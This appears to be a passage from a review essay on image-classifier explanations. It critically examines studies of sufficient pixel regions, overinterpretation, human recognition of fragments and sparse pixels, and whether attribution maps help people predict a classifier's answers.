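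Lobet and Chiaromonte also test sufficiency by multiplying the image by its weights and feeding the result back into the same network. Accuracy dropped less when training had rewarded the network for producing the same weights the second time, or when they averaged several networks. However, they note that a spurious explanation could also pass this test. A network that marks triangles by giving high weight to one corner of the image may learn to answer "triangle" whenever it is given only that corner.

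## Can people make sense of the regions that suffice for a classifier?

A sufficient region is only useful as an explanation if people can learn something from it. Some researchers test this by showing people the region and asking them to name the object. Others ask people to predict what the classifier will do with new images after seeing several explanations. These tests can give different results, because someone who can't identify a wolf from a patch of snow can still learn that the classifier labels snow "wolf".

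### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter and colleagues showed their four volunteers the same 100 CIFAR-10 images three times, revealing more of the chosen pixels each time. The volunteers correctly named 19.2% of the images with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. The classifiers were, on average, slightly more confident with 5% of the pixels than with all of them.

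The volunteers saw the sparsest versions first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The classifiers had labelled all 100 images correctly, so a volunteer's wrong answer was also a wrong prediction of the classifier's label.

Carter and colleagues call the classifiers' behaviour "overinterpretation", meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that contain nothing meaningful to people. They distinguish it from overfitting, which lowers accuracy on new images. An overinterpreting classifier can be very accurate on new images from the same source, because they contain the same patterns, but it may fail on images from elsewhere.

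Carter and colleagues also distinguish overinterpretation from the weakness behind adversarial examples, which are images altered or created to make a classifier give the wrong label. In overinterpretation, the visible pixels come unaltered from a real image. They found the same behaviour in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so such training doesn't prevent it.

I think this second distinction is less clear than it sounds. The visible pixels are unaltered, but a flat colour replaces the other 95% of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are more than $10^{80}$ ways to keep 51 of them. Searching for a combination that keeps the confidence high optimizes the image against the network, much as an attacker would. Isolated pixels on a flat background also create sharp edges that weren't in the photograph.

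### Is the mask giving the label away?

Carter and colleagues' main evidence that the pixels are informative is that new networks could learn from them, even when a network of a different design had chosen them. But the positions of the chosen pixels may encode the label, and a network of any design could learn such a code.

The flat fill doesn't produce the right label by itself, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. When the original classifiers received a random 5% of the pixels, their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. New networks trained on random pixels did much better than guessing, but much worse than those trained on the chosen pixels. It is still unclear how much of that gap comes from the contents of the chosen pixels and how much from their positions.

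Another of their experiments tested the retrained networks on intact images. When training included random crops and flips, networks trained on the chosen pixels labelled 11% to 14% of intact images correctly, compared with 21% to 37% for those trained on random pixels. We would expect this if the networks trained on the chosen pixels had learned to use the pixels' positions. However, neither group had been trained on intact images, and without the crops and flips, one of the three network designs gave the opposite result.

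A more direct test would be to paint every chosen pixel white and train a network on the resulting masks. If the network could still predict the labels, the pixels' positions must contain information about them. Carter and colleagues do not report such a test.

The choice of pixels can explain less of the accuracy in their ImageNet results. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

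| Visible pixels | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 10%, chosen by the search | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 64.5% | 55.7% |

A random tenth of the pixels is enough for most of the accuracy. Choosing the pixels instead of taking them at random adds seven points for Inception v3 and ten for ResNet50. When the right label only has to be among a network's top five, the advantage falls to about one point for ResNet50, and random pixels do slightly better for Inception v3. This could happen if the chosen positions mainly signalled the first classifier's single answer, or if the chosen pixels contained evidence for only one label.

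In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the pixels that were enough for the classifier's label were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that border pixels are enough for both training and testing, and that the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The ImageNet results come from a faster search that ranks pixels by the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, this search also favoured the edges, while the slower one mostly didn't. The slower search did favour the bottom border for one network, but not when it broke ties at random. Both searches find pixels that are enough for the label, but where those pixels lie depends partly on the search.

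### Two partial remedies

Ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks, made the sufficient sets larger. So did input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. For ResNet18, input dropout lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised accuracy on distorted versions of the images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because their volunteers did better with more pixels. But they don't report showing the larger sets to anyone. Input dropout may also enlarge a set only because the set must still suffice after losing a fifth of its pixels. The higher accuracy on distorted images is better evidence that input dropout helps.

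Carter and colleagues found that correctly labelled images had larger sufficient sets than wrongly labelled ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues later found the opposite on ImageNet, where wrongly labelled images had larger sufficient sets. The two results may not conflict, because Kelly's definition required only that the label stay the same, while Carter's required high confidence. But the size of a sufficient set is not a reliable measure of overinterpretation.

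### Fragments that people recognise

People find scattered pixels hard to recognise. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues instead looked for the smallest solid fragments that people could recognise. They repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of participants could no longer name the object. The last recognisable fragment is a "minimal recognisable configuration". An average photograph contained about 15 of them, and reducing the size or resolution of one by a further 20% made most people fail.

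In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) let people choose the regions themselves in a game called Clicktionary. One player sees a photograph and paints over the parts that seem most helpful. Each dab reveals an 18-by-18-pixel square of the 300-by-300-pixel image on a second player's blank screen. The second player types guesses until one is right, and the pair scores better if it needs fewer squares.

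The game's rules limit what the first player can communicate through the choice of squares. Painting can't stop once it starts, squares appear at random intervals, and each new square has to be close to the last one. Without these rules, the second player might guess the object from the shape of the revealed area, which would be a human version of encoding.

People may well be able to use the shapes of these regions. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), people looked at 500 composite images in which the structure of one object competed with other visual content. They picked the right object from ten options 69.8% of the time. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the opening's shape from that of the content visible through it.

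Linsley and colleagues ran two main experiments, with 46 and 14 players, and averaged the revealed squares into a map for each photograph. When they split the players randomly into two groups, the groups' maps had a correlation of 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. The players' maps had correlations of 0.33, about 0.1 and 0.03 with three kinds of attribution map for the classifier VGG16.

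They conclude that people and networks use different visual strategies. This is probably right, but the low correlations are weak evidence for it. All three attribution methods were applied to the same network, yet one matched the players' maps much better than the others, so the result depends partly on the method. A more direct test would use VGG16 as the second player and record how many squares it needs before it gives the right label.

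### Looking for machine counterparts

*Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) repeats the 2016 finding that recognition of image fragments drops sharply for people and gradually for machines. However, people had chosen those fragments. When a machine chose the fragments in a 2019 experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the network's performance dropped more than people's did.

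Funke and colleagues repeated the human procedure with BagNet-33, a network that can classify very small crops. They started with a whole photograph, kept the crop or lower-resolution copy with the highest confidence at each step, and stopped when every smaller version fell below 0.5. The drop at that point averaged 0.99, measured against the best of the smaller versions. The human study used the worst one, which makes the drop look larger.

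I wouldn't compare 0.99 directly with the human figure of 0.71. The human figure is a difference between shares of people, who vary in what they can recognise, while 0.99 is the change in one network's confidence, which can jump from almost 1 to almost 0.

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020), networks trained on small patches showed the same abrupt failure. The images were greyscale, 32 by 32 pixels, with ten possible labels. A patch counted as minimal if the network's confidence in the correct label was above 0.5 for that patch but 0.5 or less for every patch two pixels smaller inside it. Each image had about 21 minimal patches, not counting near-duplicates. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 at the next size down.

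Fonaryov and Lindenbaum report that people usually couldn't recognise these patches, which they attribute to the short list of labels. Choosing between ten labels requires only enough evidence to rule out the other nine, while people in the 2016 study could give any answer. A fragment that is barely enough for an open question may therefore contain far more than a ten-way choice requires, so shrinking it a little should have little effect on the network's output. They tested this by shrinking the fragments that people could barely recognise in two of the original photographs, an aeroplane and a bird. Their networks' confidence fell by only 0.11 on average.

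This explanation is plausible for the fragments, but it can't account for the result on scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues' volunteers chose from the same ten labels as the classifiers and still averaged 19.2% accuracy. People and networks therefore seem to differ in which evidence they can use, as well as in how many answers they have to consider.

Part of the difference may be that networks rely more on small local details. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* found that even for sketches, which have little texture, the features that networks needed mostly spanned no more than 4% to 5% of the image.

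Newer models that combine vision and language still have trouble assembling fragments. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that three such models matched or outperformed people at recognising ordinary objects, but had great difficulty with most tests of more basic visual abilities. Some of those tests used rotated or fragmented objects. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested 11 models on pictures in which the object can be recognised only by combining local cues. On average, the models recognised the object 18.7% of the time, far less often than in ordinary reference images.

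### Guessing the machine's label

People who can't name an object from an image may still be able to guess what a classifier would call it. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with images that look meaningless or misleading but that a network labels confidently. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label.

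In the first experiment, about 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. For each one, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A random alternative can make the choice easy, because a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel whatever the network responded to. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the bagel. People still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice, but the share of images where they chose it more often than chance fell from 94% to 71%.

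A third experiment offered all 48 labels at once. 88% of participants chose AlexNet's label more often than chance, but chance was only about 2%, so a participant could beat it and still miss AlexNet's label on most images. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were similar when participants labelled the images themselves instead of guessing AlexNet's answer.

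Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people probably couldn't identify most of these labels without seeing some options, but they reply that networks also have to choose from a fixed list. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers made a more general criticism in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They argued that people and networks agree much less than it had seemed, and that the agreement depends on the images and the design of the experiment.

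None of these images came from a sufficiency test, but Carter and colleagues in effect ran a ten-way version of the same task, in which people scored 19.2%. For a rough comparison, suppose people know the answer for some images and guess on the rest. To average 19.2% with ten options, they would have to know the answer for about 10% of the images. With only two options, the same people would score about 55%, well below 74%. They would probably score somewhat higher than that, since a vague clue such as blue pixels helps more with two options than with ten. Still, the comparison suggests that people understand AlexNet's abstract patterns better than the sparse pixels that are enough for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

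### Regions that people would have chosen

Carter and colleagues argue that a good explanation need not highlight regions that people find sensible. If a classifier relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation should show them, and a method designed to match human expectations would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for the same regions. Three experts in art or design marked the parts of photographs that explained labels such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". Dadras and colleagues then replaced those parts with the average colour and recorded how far a classifier's raw score for the label fell. They did the same with regions from several automatic methods.

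| Region replaced | Overlap with the experts' regions | Fall in the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' regions | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| Random, same area | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Network trained on human-marked regions (U-Net) | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| Best match to the experts from a set of candidates | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Candidates chosen with a template for each label | 0.41 | 1.75 |

Replacing the experts' regions lowered the classifier's score much more than replacing random ones. But among the automatic methods, the regions that overlapped most with the experts' lowered it least. The table therefore shows that overlap with the experts' regions is a poor substitute for testing the classifier. It doesn't establish which method best identifies what the classifier uses, because the regions differ in size and replacing more of a photograph usually lowers the score more. This experiment measures necessity,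 but the same caution about overlap applies to sufficiency.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated attribution maps from 1 to 5. One rating, called "sufficiency", was for whether the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. This rating measures people's opinions and doesn't require hiding any part of the image, so a map can score well even if the highlighted region isn't enough for the classifier's label.

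### Predicting the classifier

A stricter test of understanding is whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's answers. The test has to include some of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 bird photographs correctly. A participant who knows birds well could ignore the explanations, name each bird, and predict the classifier's answer correctly 90 times. If the classifier were wrong on half of the photographs, the same strategy would work only 50 times.

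*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore scores the two abilities separately. Its participants choose a bird species after seeing an explanation. One score is how often they choose the true species, and the other is how often they choose the species the model predicted, right or wrong. With the paper's proposed explanation method, participants' average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 when they named the bird correctly and 2.32 when they didn't.

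In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw heat maps of photographs containing at least two kinds of object and had to identify the object each map was for. This tests whether people can read a map, which they must do before they can learn from it. But a person could identify the object without knowing what the model would do with another photograph.

The clearest evidence that sufficient sets are useful to people comes from Shitole and colleagues' graphs, which helped students predict a classifier's confidence. But each question was about the photograph its graph described, so the result doesn't show that students would do better on a photograph they hadn't seen explained.

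A controlled study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a classifier's answers for new images. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions, and those in the explanation groups also saw attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images. For one of the three datasets, the researchers deliberately biased a classifier that tells huskies from wolves. Another dataset involved a task that untrained people find hard, so participants had to learn the classifier's strategy instead of relying on what they already knew.

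The study also gave one group uninformative explanations, to test whether any explanation would help simply by making people look more carefully. This group predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people who had no explanations. A bad explanation can therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to check explanations before showing them to anyone.

We still need to know whether better scores on such checks lead people to make better predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this, although it uses graphs of measurements over time instead of photographs. Participants learned how a simulated AI sorted the graphs into two classes, with heat maps showing which part of each graph supposedly determined the decision. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew the part it really used, and they gave different groups heat maps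 that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They then withheld the heat maps and measured how well each group predicted the AI's answers.

That experiment varies correctness, and a sufficient region can still be incorrect in this sense, for example if the classifier ignores it. The experiments described here do not show whether regions with higher sufficiency scores help people predict a classifier's answers better. To find out, researchers could show different groups of people regions of the same size but with different sufficiency scores, then ask everyone to predict the classifier's answers for new images without explanations.

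The regions would need to be the same size because people usually recognise more when more pixels are visible, even if the classifier doesn't need the extra pixels.
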